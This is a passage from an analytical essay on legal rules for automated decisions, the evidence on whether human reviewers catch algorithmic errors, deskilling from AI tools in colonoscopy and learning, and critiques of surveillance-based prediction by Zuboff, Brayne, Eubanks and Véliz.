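Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law, but people can usually still ask for a human to intervene. The rule gives organisations a reason to put a person at the end of an automated process and say that she made the decision.

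A German bank refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in choosing whether to lend. Otherwise a gap in the law could have left the woman without an explanation, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and the rules on automated decisions would not have required SCHUFA to explain it.

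In a hypothetical example of how the test might work, two banks each receive 1,000 loan applications, and a clerk at each bank signs every decision.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a low score | 200 | 200 |
| Refused | 196 (98%) | 120 (60%) |
| Applicants with an adequate score | 800 | 800 |
| Refused | 80 (10%) | 80 (10%) |

At Bank A, a low score almost always leads to refusal, which is similar to what the German court that referred the case had found there. The score could therefore count as the decision even though a clerk signs the letter. This is harder to argue at Bank B, where clerks lend to 40% of people with low scores. But the court did not set a percentage, and refusal rates alone can't prove influence, because Bank A's clerks might have refused the same people after reading their bank statements. A court would also want to know how the clerks work, including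 how often they open a file before refusing a loan.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the design of systems rather than individual decisions. Providers of "high-risk" systems, including many used for hiring, credit and public benefits, must build them so that people can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias and reverse their output. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article specifies how much time a reviewer must have. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most of these uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

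The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Since February 2026, organisations have been able to make most significant decisions this way if they tell people and let them object, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. When organisations judge whether human involvement was meaningful, they must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can further define what counts as meaningful involvement.

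In many cases, British law now guarantees human review only after the decision and only to those who request it. American experience suggests that few people will ask. Potter reports that patients appealed about 12% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2023, although more than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

### Whether oversight protects judgement

All these laws rest on the assumption that a person with the right powers will catch a tool's mistakes. Green tested that assumption in a 2021 paper that examined 41 oversight policies. He argued that people generally can't do what the policies require, and that the policies make matters worse by giving governments a reason to adopt tools that would otherwise look unacceptable. He would require an agency to show that a tool suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and to submit this evidence for public approval before using the tool.

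*Putting a human in the loop* (2024), an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, supports both parts of his argument. They asked 292 people online to choose between an algorithm's help and another person's in a prediction task. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, although it was no more accurate. When they could monitor and adjust its recommendations, that share rose by 7 percentage points, so the promise of oversight made the algorithm more acceptable. But participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, and allowing them to intervene made the results worse.

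But the participants were not professionals and had no case files that might have revealed a mistake, so the experiment is good evidence about reviewers who have authority but little information or expertise. Defenders of oversight can point to Allegheny County, where trained staff with access to family records were less likely to follow a score when a fault had made it wrong. Lee and colleagues also cite Schechtman and colleagues' randomised trial of an advising programme at Georgia State University, in which the researchers estimated that about two-thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information the algorithm lacked.

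But reviewers with information and authority may still use them unfairly. Lee and colleagues also cite Albright's finding that Kentucky judges more often overrode the recommendation in favour of harsher bail conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. These overrides widened racial disparities in detention.

Another defence is that review has a purpose beyond accuracy, which is to let people be heard by someone who must answer for the decision. That is a good reason to provide a hearing, but it doesn't justify having someone sign a file they haven't read. Green's proposal deals with this better than a general requirement for human involvement, because an agency would have to show what its own reviewers can accomplish.

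### Remedies and their evidence

Making reviewers reach a decision before they see the score has the best experimental support. Among the veterinary radiologists described earlier, making a provisional diagnosis first roughly halved the effect of the AI's red flags. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, designs that made people think before using an AI's advice, including one that asked for their own answer first, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants liked these designs less. The method can also make people ignore good advice, and reviewers need time to make a real first decision, since someone with 90 seconds would probably just guess.

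The evidence for written reasons is more mixed. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. But Kentucky's judges could meet the requirement to give a reason with a couple of words. Requiring reasons only for overrides also makes it easier for staff to agree with the tool than to override it. A fairer rule would require staff to cite a fact from the file whether they follow the tool or override it.

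Written reasons can also be used to defend decisions instead of to examine them. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reports that the insurer Humana changed the templates its reviewers used to explain decisions. A lead medical director called some of the new wording "important for denial purposes" and wanted it included to help the company "uphold a denial on appeal".

Audits can reveal a failing review process, as the federal inspectors' figures on appeals did, but there is less evidence that they improve reviewers' decisions. An audit limited to overrides would miss the main problem, because the worst reviewers never override the tool. Auditors need to reopen a random sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed with it. If they reopened 400 denials that nobody had appealed and found 40 wrong, they could estimate an error rate of 10%, plus or minus about 3 percentage points.

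The sample has to be random because appeals can be a misleading guide to how often decisions are wrong. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group explored using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer with such a model could correct the mistakes that patients were likely to challenge and leave the rest uncorrected.

The remaining proposal is to give each official a limited number of overrides. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model how a caseworker should spend them when she assigns scarce housing to homeless families. She should override the default when

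Δ ≥ W(k) − W(k − 1)

where Δ is the benefit of overriding it in the present case and W(k) is the benefit she can expect from future cases if she has k overrides left. Suppose she has one override and two decisions to make. Half the time the default is already the best choice, and in the other half an override would give people an average of 10 more months of stable housing. Saving the override for the second decision is worth 5 months on average, so she should use it on the first only if the gain would be at least 5.

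If every possible gain doubled, this threshold would double too, and she would override just as often. How often she overrides depends on how the gains vary. If a few cases offer enormous gains, she should save her overrides for them, but she has less reason to wait if the gains are all similar.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers departed from the usual pattern more often when places had recently opened up, on Mondays and early in the financial year. But the researchers had to infer the default rule from past decisions, and staffing and intake schedules could explain the timing. They also did not test whether allowing a fixed number of overrides leads to better decisions than unlimited discretion.

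naviHealth's 1% target worked much like such a budget, except that it counted days instead of cases. A budget encourages people to save their overrides for the cases that most need them, but it has to be large enough to cover those cases. A coordinator who has used up her extra days on a patient with pneumonia has none left for the next patient, even if his forecast is just as wrong.

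## Whether reliance on algorithms causes deskilling

A reviewer can catch a tool's mistakes only if she can do at least part of the task herself, and using the tool every day may weaken that ability. This loss, called deskilling, may go unnoticed until someone has to work without the tool or check it.

A radiologist who relies on AI may lose the ability to read scans well on her own. A younger colleague who trained with AI from the first day may never acquire that ability, which Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, call "upskilling inhibition". People may also no longer need a skill. Most accountants today would be slow at adding long columns of figures by hand, but their clients are no worse off. Researchers can detect a lost skill by testing the same people before and after they use a tool, but to detect a skill that people never acquired, they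 have to compare those who trained with the tool to those who trained without it.

### Braverman on work and control

"Deskilling" also has an older meaning, a reduction in the skill that a job requires. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman, a former metalworker, argued that managers in capitalist firms take the planning of work away from the people who do it and divide the rest into simple steps, which makes workers cheaper and easier to control. In his view, technology made this possible but didn't require it. Machinists could have programmed the new automatic machine tools themselves, but firms gave the programming to office staff. The main reply is that managers often have other aims. Andrew Friedman argued in 1977 that firms give many skilled workers "responsible autonomy" because the firms depend on these workers' cooperation. Later studies of occupations found that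 some jobs lost skill while others gained it.

Braverman's argument fits naviHealth's care coordinators fairly well. A nurse who had to keep her patients' stays within 1% of a forecast still knew how to assess a patient, but her employer had made it risky to act on what she knew. Doctors in the best-known study of deskilling by AI faced no such pressure. They kept all their authority, and the tool only marked places on a screen.

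### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

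Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and on average they had almost 28 years' experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced a system that marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the system was switched on.

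The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the AI system arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, while doctors were getting used to it. The share that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

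The doctors don't seem to have missed more of the most dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed almost the same, and the doctors found cancer in six patients before the change and eight after it. These numbers are too small to rule out a difference.

### Why AI did not make up the loss

Even in examinations with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients (186 of 734), a lower rate than before. The table applies the published rates to 1,000 patients.

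| Examinations | Patients in whom doctors find an adenoma |
|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 284 |
| Afterwards, if none used AI | 224 |
| Afterwards, if half used AI | 239 |
| Afterwards, with the actual mix (53% used AI) | 240 |
| Afterwards, if all used AI | 253 |

Any mix of aided and unaided examinations gives a rate between 22.4% and 25.3%, below the earlier 28.4%. If these figures measured only the system's effect, the centres would have found more adenomas if they had never installed it. But the gap between 25.3% and 28.4% was not statistically significant after adjustment, so it could be due to chance.

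This is hard to reconcile with research in which AI improved detection. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not.

One explanation is that the Polish centres saw different patients after the change. If the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, the doctors might have found them in about 22.4% of such patients even before the change. AI would then have raised detection to 25.3%, as the trials would predict, and no doctor would have lost skill.

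Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation. In many trials, the doctors who examine patients without AI may also use it at other times. If exposure has made them worse without it, the trial compares AI with a weakened control group:

gain in the trial = (with AI − originally without AI) + (originally without AI − without AI after exposure)

With the Polish figures, this is (25.3 − 28.4) + (28.4 − 22.4) = −3.1 + 6.0 = 2.9 percentage points. A trial that began after the system arrived would have shown a gain of 2.9 points from using it, although detection with the system was 3.1 points lower than before it arrived. Zhou cautions that testing this idea would require checking whether the control doctors in each trial had already used AI.

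A large American study avoids most of the problem of control doctors whose skills AI may already have weakened. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 randomly selected facilities that received AI devices from the health service for US veterans with 97 that did not. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The control doctors had no devices at work, so weakened skills in that group can't explain the relative gain of 4.9 percentage points.

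That gain is smaller than the 8 points in the earlier trials, which may have overstated the benefit for the reason the Polish researchers suggest. It may also be smaller because some veterans' doctors left the device off for some examinations. The researchers in the veterans' study had no record of which examinations used AI, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, so they could not tell whether doctors got worse without it.

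### Objections to the Polish study

After the system arrived, the share of men among the patients rose from 38% to 45%, and the patients' median age fell from 62 to 59. Men are more likely to have adenomas, so the higher share of men should have raised detection, while the lower age should have reduced it. The researchers adjusted for both.

The researchers could not adjust for every difference between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, about a month after the centres began using AI. The centres used the freed time to examine more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. For 37% of the unaided examinations, the researchers did not know why the patient had come. Zhou adds that they had no data on how long doctors spent looking for growths, which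 strongly affects how many they find. She also says it is unclear whether the centres had randomly assigned all the later patients examined without AI.

Detection also fell more in some groups than in others. It dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's drop could be due to chance. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest. This might mean that better doctors had more skill to lose, but unusually high rates also tend to fall back towards the average without a particular cause.

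Budzyń and colleagues chose a short period to limit the influence of other changes. The short period also makes a true loss of skill less plausible, because people with decades of practice don't usually forget how to do something in three months. The researchers suggest that regular use of AI makes doctors less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. If so, the doctors could still find adenomas but were not looking as hard. Patients would be harmed either way, but doctors can regain concentration faster than they can relearn what to look for.

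van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published letter about the study, describe the change as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots growths, a doctor may spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. This is possible, but the study didn't measure those other skills, so it provides no evidence of a gain to set against the loss.

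Another letter pointed out that the study had left out sessile serrated lesions, which are flat and harder to see. In their reply, the Polish researchers agreed that including them might reveal a larger loss. They described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect was real.

### Later studies of the same task

A Norwegian trial tested whether doctors get worse at colonoscopy after AI is taken away. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

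| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the researchers removed AI than before they introduced it. For the experienced doctors, the raw counts give a 95% interval from about 5 points worse to 3 points better, so a lasting 6-point loss like the one in Poland is unlikely. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, yet they were no better than before AI once the researchers adjusted for the patients they saw. The trial can't show whether AI slowed their learning, because it had no comparison group of beginners who never used AI.

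The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may therefore be temporary. In a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), the doctors also kept using AI. They worked at one hospital for three years, in rooms with AI and rooms without it. Their unaided detection did not decline, and the doctors who had been better at the start improved.

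*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the Japanese study, called it reassuring but noted that the research team included developers of the AI system. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers acknowledged that using AI might have improved doctors' unaided work. Three years of ordinary practice might also have improved it, and could have concealed a small loss of skill from using AI.

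The detection rate may also be the wrong measure of skill. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), the letter that prompted the reply, Henry and East point out that the Japanese doctors found more invasive cancers without AI, and suggest that AI may draw attention to trivial growths. The counts were only 31 without AI and 16 with it, and the researchers replied that these tumours were too large for AI to make much difference, so the patients examined with and without AI had probably differed.

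The colonoscopy studies give some reason to think that experienced doctors may do worse on days without a tool they have come to expect, but little evidence that they permanently lose the skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

### Pilots and manual flying

Some evidence on deskilling comes from aviation, which has a longer history of automation. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation had taken over, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument.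 Pilots who kept following the flight in their heads while the automation was on seemed to retain these skills better.

Manual skills can also fade. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reported in 2016 that long-haul pilots were less precise than short-haul pilots when they flew a simulated approach manually. Long-haul pilots make far fewer landings, so the difference may reflect the number of flights as much as the automation in each one. Casner's results are more relevant to judges and caseworkers, whose work is mostly interpreting information and noticing when something doesn't fit.

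### Learning with generative tools

Experiments with language models provide better evidence about people who never acquire a skill, because researchers can assign some learners to use a tool and others to work without it. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a trial by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. All could search the web, and the researchers also prompted half to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was particularly wide on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an engineer needs to check what an AI has written.

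The engineers took the quiz straight after a short task, so the trial can't show how their skills would have developed over a year. How they used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who asked it to explain concepts did better than those who had it write the code, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to either approach.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger experiment, published in 2025, with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with a standard chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than students who practised without AI, but did 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. Another group used a version that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers. They did even better in practice, and about as well in the exam as the students who had practised without AI.

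A well-designed tool can also improve learning. In a 2025 experiment in a Harvard physics course, Gregory Kestin and colleagues found that students learned more from an AI tutor than from an active-learning class on the same material, and in less time. They had built the tutor to lead students through problems step by step. Most tools in courts, agencies and hospitals are meant to get work done, so they are more like the chatbot that gave the Turkish students answers.

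There is less evidence about how predictive tools affect beginners, and some of it is favourable. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three endoscopists who trained with AI with three who trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations each, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer looking, perhaps because they had learned from frequent alerts to inspect the bowel carefully.

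The study covered 6,000 patients but only six doctors, and nobody had randomly assigned the doctors to a method of training. Orzeszko and colleagues cite a range of 14% to 36% in trainees' detection rates, so one unusually good doctor in the AI group could account for much of the difference.

### When a lost skill matters

A weaker unaided skill does little harm if the tool is nearly always available and makes up for it. Let U₀ be the success rate before people used the tool, U₁ their unaided rate afterwards, and A their rate with the tool. The institution does better overall if it uses the tool in a share of cases greater than

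(U₀ − U₁) / (A − U₁)

If the control groups in the 44 colonoscopy trials were weakened, and doctors had originally found adenomas in 42.7% of patients instead of 36.7%, a clinic would have to use AI in more than 75% of examinations to find adenomas in more patients than before. That threshold is the 6-point loss divided by the 8-point gain from AI. With the Polish figures, the threshold is about 200%, so even using AI in every examination would not make up the loss.

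An institution therefore has to consider how often and for how long the tool will be unavailable. Scientific American describes a group of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When their firm removed it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Losing such a system affects all its users at once, so the firm can't pass the work to a colleague who still knows how to do it.

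Deskilling can do harm in unusual cases even when the tool never breaks down. The veterans' facilities found more adenomas with AI but, after adjustment, no more sessile serrated lesions. A doctor who had learned to wait for the tool to mark a growth might miss more serrated lesions than before, even as her adenoma detection rate improved. In a court or welfare agency, the equivalent case is a person whose circumstances are missing from the data.

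The need to check the tool matters most for human review. A reviewer who can no longer assess a case herself cannot meaningfully review the tool's output, even if she has the authority and time. Unlike an outage, this loss of skill may go unnoticed for years, because she agrees with the tool and the work gets done. An institution can safely let a skill disappear only if it has another way to handle breakdowns, unusual cases and errors.

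Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals schedule regular work or simulations with AI switched off, and measure doctors' performance separately with and without it. These measurements would at least reveal any loss of skill. Nobody has established how much unaided practice is enough, and practising without AI on real patients could deprive those patients of its benefit.

### Who pays for training

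Maintaining a skill is also an economic problem, because the employer who pays for practice may not get the benefit. Suppose an hour of unaided training costs a hospital $100 in slower work and makes a young doctor worth $150 more to whoever later employs her. If half the doctors leave, the hospital can expect only $75 in return, so it will not provide the training, even though the hour is worth more than it costs.

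Beginners have traditionally covered part of the cost of their training by doing routine work. In a model by Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo (2025), experts have less reason to take on apprentices when AI can do that work, because the apprentices' labour is no longer worth much. Training may then shrink or stop, even if experts become more productive.

Enrique Ide (2025) models how skills can be lost between generations of workers. In his model, automating entry-level tasks raises output at once, but fewer young workers learn from experienced ones, so there is less knowledge to pass on later. He roughly estimates that this could reduce long-run annual growth in US output per person by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points. AI assistants can make up for some of the lost learning by helping people who never acquired the skill, but they also give beginners less reason to acquire it.

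In a model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar (2026), people who work out what to do in their own cases also add a little to the knowledge their community shares. A doctor who investigates a strange symptom, for example, may publish what she finds. When AI gives people good enough advice about their own cases, they make less effort and contribute less. Each person gains from the advice, but shared knowledge can shrink until everyone is worse off. Beyond a certain point, more accurate advice makes this more likely.

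These models show how the harm could arise, but not that it is happening. They also depend on the assumption that people's knowledge remains necessary. If AI systems could discover and pass on what doctors now learn from experience, a fall in human expertise would do less damage. The colonoscopy tools can't do this, since they learn what a growth looks like from images that people have labelled.

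## The critique of surveillance-based prediction

Braverman thought that managers used technology to take the planning of work away from workers. The social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff studied a handful of American companies that were introducing computers. In her book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), she argued that computers can automate a task by doing it in a person's place. They can also "informate" it, her word for producing a detailed record of the work that people can read and learn from.

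Companies could share this record with workers so that they understood the whole process better, or managers could use it to watch them. Rob Lucas, reviewing Zuboff's career in *New Left Review*, writes that she worried the second use would leave people "serving a smart machine". But Breckenridge points out in *Capitalism without Surveillance?* that Zuboff's book also showed how easily workers sabotaged or gamed systems that monitored them.

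The software that gives a child-protection worker a risk score for a family may also record every time she departs from the score. Her manager can then use that record to press her to follow the scores more often.

### Zuboff's later argument

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Zuboff turned from employees to the users of online services. Her history begins at Google, where investors were growing impatient for profits around 2001. The company had used search records to improve its search engine, and now also used them to predict which advertisements each person would click. Its income rose by 3,590% between 2000 and 2004, according to Broca's *Surveil and Predict* (2019).

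Zuboff thinks other firms copied Google, and that the model then spread to insurance, finance, health and retail. Her argument has four premises:

1. Firms collect more data about people's behaviour than they need to provide a service. She calls the excess "behavioural surplus".
2. They turn this surplus into predictions and sell them.
3. Buyers pay more for predictions that are more certain.
4. The surest way to predict what people will do is to shape it.

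She concludes that firms that sell predictions will move from observing people towards controlling them. One of her examples is the mobile game Pokémon Go, which sent players to real places to catch imaginary creatures. Businesses such as McDonald's and Starbucks paid a set price for each player's visit. Suppose the price is 50 cents, and 20 of every 1,000 players would have walked into a café anyway. The game's owner earns $10 from those 20 visits. If it puts a rare creature in the café and 60 of the 1,000 come, it earns $30 without getting better at forecasting where people go.

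### Data, profit and competition

The first premise depends on distinguishing surplus data from the data a service needs. Lucas doubts that this is possible, because using data doesn't use it up. Google can use the same record of a search to improve its search engine and to choose advertisements. Lucas also credits Evgeny Morozov, who reviewed the book in *The Baffler* in 2019, with the point that it is odd to call data stolen when the person it describes loses nothing by the copying.

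Zuboff's defenders could restate the premise in terms of purpose. People typed searches into Google to find things, and the company used those searches for something else. This version doesn't need a measurable surplus, and it is close to the rule in European data protection law that organisations should collect data for specified purposes. But it no longer describes a new kind of capitalism, since a government can also reuse data for a purpose nobody agreed to.

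The second premise describes some firms better than others. Google sells advertising space and uses predictions to fill it. Breckenridge finds no real evidence in Zuboff's book that Google, Facebook, Amazon or Microsoft run a market in the predictions themselves. Data brokers and credit bureaus, which are much older than Google, do sell information about individuals, but Zuboff says almost nothing about them. In the 1920s, American lenders who financed car purchases shared reports on who had repaid, and landlords and employers now use the credit scores that grew out of such reports. The history of credit scoring is more relevant to institutional decisions, because customers use the scores to make decisions about individuals.

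Lucas's most damaging objection is to the third premise. Most of the revenue of Google and Facebook comes from other companies' advertising budgets, and customers have only so much to spend. Suppose a woman will buy one pair of shoes this month, and the shop that sells them will make $40. Five shops with equal chances of getting the sale would each pay up to $8 to advertise to her, or $40 in total. If Google could guarantee the sale to one shop, that shop would pay up to $40 and the other four nothing, so certainty would not increase what Google can charge. Google could charge more only if it could make her buy shoes she would not otherwise have bought, and her income limits how often that can happen.

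A platform might still want better predictions to take advertisers from its rivals, so competition could push firms towards accuracy even if total spending stayed the same. Morozov complains that Zuboff doesn't seriously test ordinary explanations like this one, in which firms collect data to compete for profit and market power. She explains their behaviour by the "imperatives" of surveillance capitalism, which comes close to saying that they do it because they are surveillance capitalists. Breckenridge adds that the firms are often in fierce conflict with one another, which makes it hard to see them as a single controlling power.

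### How well the shaping works

Critics also doubt that firms can control behaviour as well as Zuboff fears. Breckenridge's counterexample is the advertisement for something you searched for three years ago. Much of Zuboff's evidence comes from what executives and engineers have said about their own products. For instance, she quotes a company that boasted it could predict "any sort of human behavior". Broca calls the digital economy "an economy of promises", in which companies benefit from exaggerating to investors, and thinks Zuboff treats these promises as descriptions of what the products can do. He also notes that advertisers had similar ambitions in the 1920s.

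Facebook's own experiments suggest that the effects are real but small. In one, published by Adam Kramer and colleagues in 2014, the company hid some cheerful posts from users. The share of positive words in those users' own posts fell by about a tenth of a percentage point. In another, published by Robert Bond and colleagues in 2012, about 61 million Americans saw a message on election day in 2010 encouraging them to vote. The researchers estimated that it produced about 340,000 extra votes, or one for every 180 people who saw it.

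Zuboff's defenders can reply that 340,000 votes is a lot, and that a firm can affect an election without controlling any particular person. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks small effects are harmless, but it doesn't support the claim that firms are approaching certainty about individuals. The message left 179 of 180 people doing what they would have done anyway, so it did little to make any one person's behaviour more predictable.

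They can also reply that a prediction doesn't have to be right to do harm. An insurer that wrongly rates someone as a dangerous driver can still raise her premium. This reply is stronger, but it departs from Zuboff's theory, since it concerns what an institution does with a prediction and would apply even to an institution that sold nothing.

### Police and welfare agencies

Lucas thinks the data matter most where people can't walk away. A suspect can't ignore the police the way a shopper can ignore an advertisement. Zuboff's account of profit doesn't explain why the police want predictions, because they don't need to sell them. They can act on a forecast by stopping or arresting someone.

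The sociologist Sarah Brayne observed and interviewed officers of the Los Angeles Police Department for a 2017 article and a book, *Predict and Surveil* (2020). In one programme, officers gave people points to identify "chronic offenders". A person got five points for each of four facts: a violent criminal history, an arrest with a handgun, gang membership, and being on parole or probation. Every contact with the police added another point.

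Suppose two men each start with 10 points, and each police stop adds one. Officers look for the first man because he lives in an area they patrol heavily, and they stop him six times in a year. He now has 16 points and the second man still has 10, although neither has committed a crime. The higher total gives officers a reason to stop the first man again. Brayne found that the department's databases had come to include people with no direct police contact, through sources such as cameras that read number plates. Officers objected to devices that tracked their own cars.

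Later evidence supports her concern about lists of people. The department's inspector general found in 2019 that officers had applied the programme inconsistently, and the department ended it that year. Jessica Saunders and colleagues studied a list of 426 people in Chicago whom an algorithm had rated as likely to be involved in gun violence. They reported in 2016 that people on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who weren't on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Officers may have used the list to find suspects.

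The evidence on forecasts of where crime will happen is more mixed. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated a forecasting program using drug-crime records from Oakland, California. It would have sent police mainly to poorer neighbourhoods with more non-white residents, although surveys suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. But in a randomised trial in Los Angeles, published in 2018, Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. Brantingham had co-founded the company that sold the algorithm. The trial couldn't show that either method was fair, because both might have had the same bias.

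Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, studied three American welfare systems for *Automating Inequality* (2018). Indiana's system applied fixed rules to benefit applications and treated small paperwork mistakes as a failure to cooperate. The state denied about a million applications in three years, 54% more than in the three years before. Los Angeles ranked homeless people for housing by their answers to an intimate questionnaire. In Allegheny County, Eubanks spent time with the staff who screened child abuse reports. One screener told her that when her own research didn't match the system's score, the screener had usually missed something.

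Eubanks's main objection to the Allegheny tool was that its data came largely from public services, which hold far more records on poor families than on families that pay for private therapists or drug clinics. She feared that the tool would treat poverty as a sign of bad parenting and that screeners would learn to defer to it.

The later studies contradict part of this argument, since Allegheny County's workers resisted faulty scores and a similar tool in Colorado reduced injuries to children. Neither finding resolves her objection about the data, because a tool can reduce injuries overall and still subject poor families to closer surveillance than rich ones. The Dutch benefits scandal shows how much harm can follow when officials treat poverty as a sign of fraud.

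### Véliz on prophecy

The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues more generally in *Prophecy*, published in April 2026, that forecasts about people are exercises of power, whoever makes them. She traces the practice from the oracle at Delphi to machine learning. The Kirkus review of the book quotes her thesis that predictions are "often power moves disguised as quests for knowledge".

Carissa Véliz argues that a prediction such as "This defendant will miss court" can't be a fact, even though it sounds like a description, because the future doesn't exist yet. She draws on J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some sentences act on the world instead of describing it, as when an official pronounces two people married. In an interview, McBrien, Véliz and Patja's *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (2026), she describes many predictions as "veiled commands". Even "it's going to rain"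 means something like "take your umbrella".

A forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, but people respond to what others expect of them. Véliz gives the example of a teacher who tells a student that she is going to fail. In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, she draws her boldest conclusion from this, that when forecasts about people become more accurate, it is because someone is determining what they will do, just as the easiest way to know where a man will be tomorrow is to jail him.

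The jail example shows that control makes people predictable, but not that predictable people are under someone's control. A defendant who has attended every hearing for ten years will probably attend the next one, and a court that predicts this hasn't made her attend. Véliz's conclusion also leaves out forecasts that improve simply because somebody collected better data. In practice, though, forecasts about individual lives still have low accuracy. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats the poor results of the Fragile Families Challenge as a warning to governments that want to use such forecasts, but notes that wrongly believing lives to be unpredictable would also have drawbacks, such as less effective policies.

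Véliz makes a better point about bail and sentencing. A defendant accused of missing a hearing can produce evidence that she was there, but if a court jails her because she might miss the next one, she can correct mistakes in her file but can't prove that she would have come. Véliz also recalls the British government's attempt to predict students' grades when the pandemic stopped them from sitting exams. The students protested together in public, and the government backed down. She thinks this was unusual, because most people harmed by an algorithm are on their own and may not know that one was involved.

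When McBrien asked why people shouldn't both predict and prepare, Véliz said they should. She checks a weather app every day, and one of her favourite uses of AI is predicting which molecules might make new antibiotics, because scientists then test them in a laboratory. She objects to acting on forecasts about people without that kind of test, though the book's wider claims can suggest that she opposes prediction in general.

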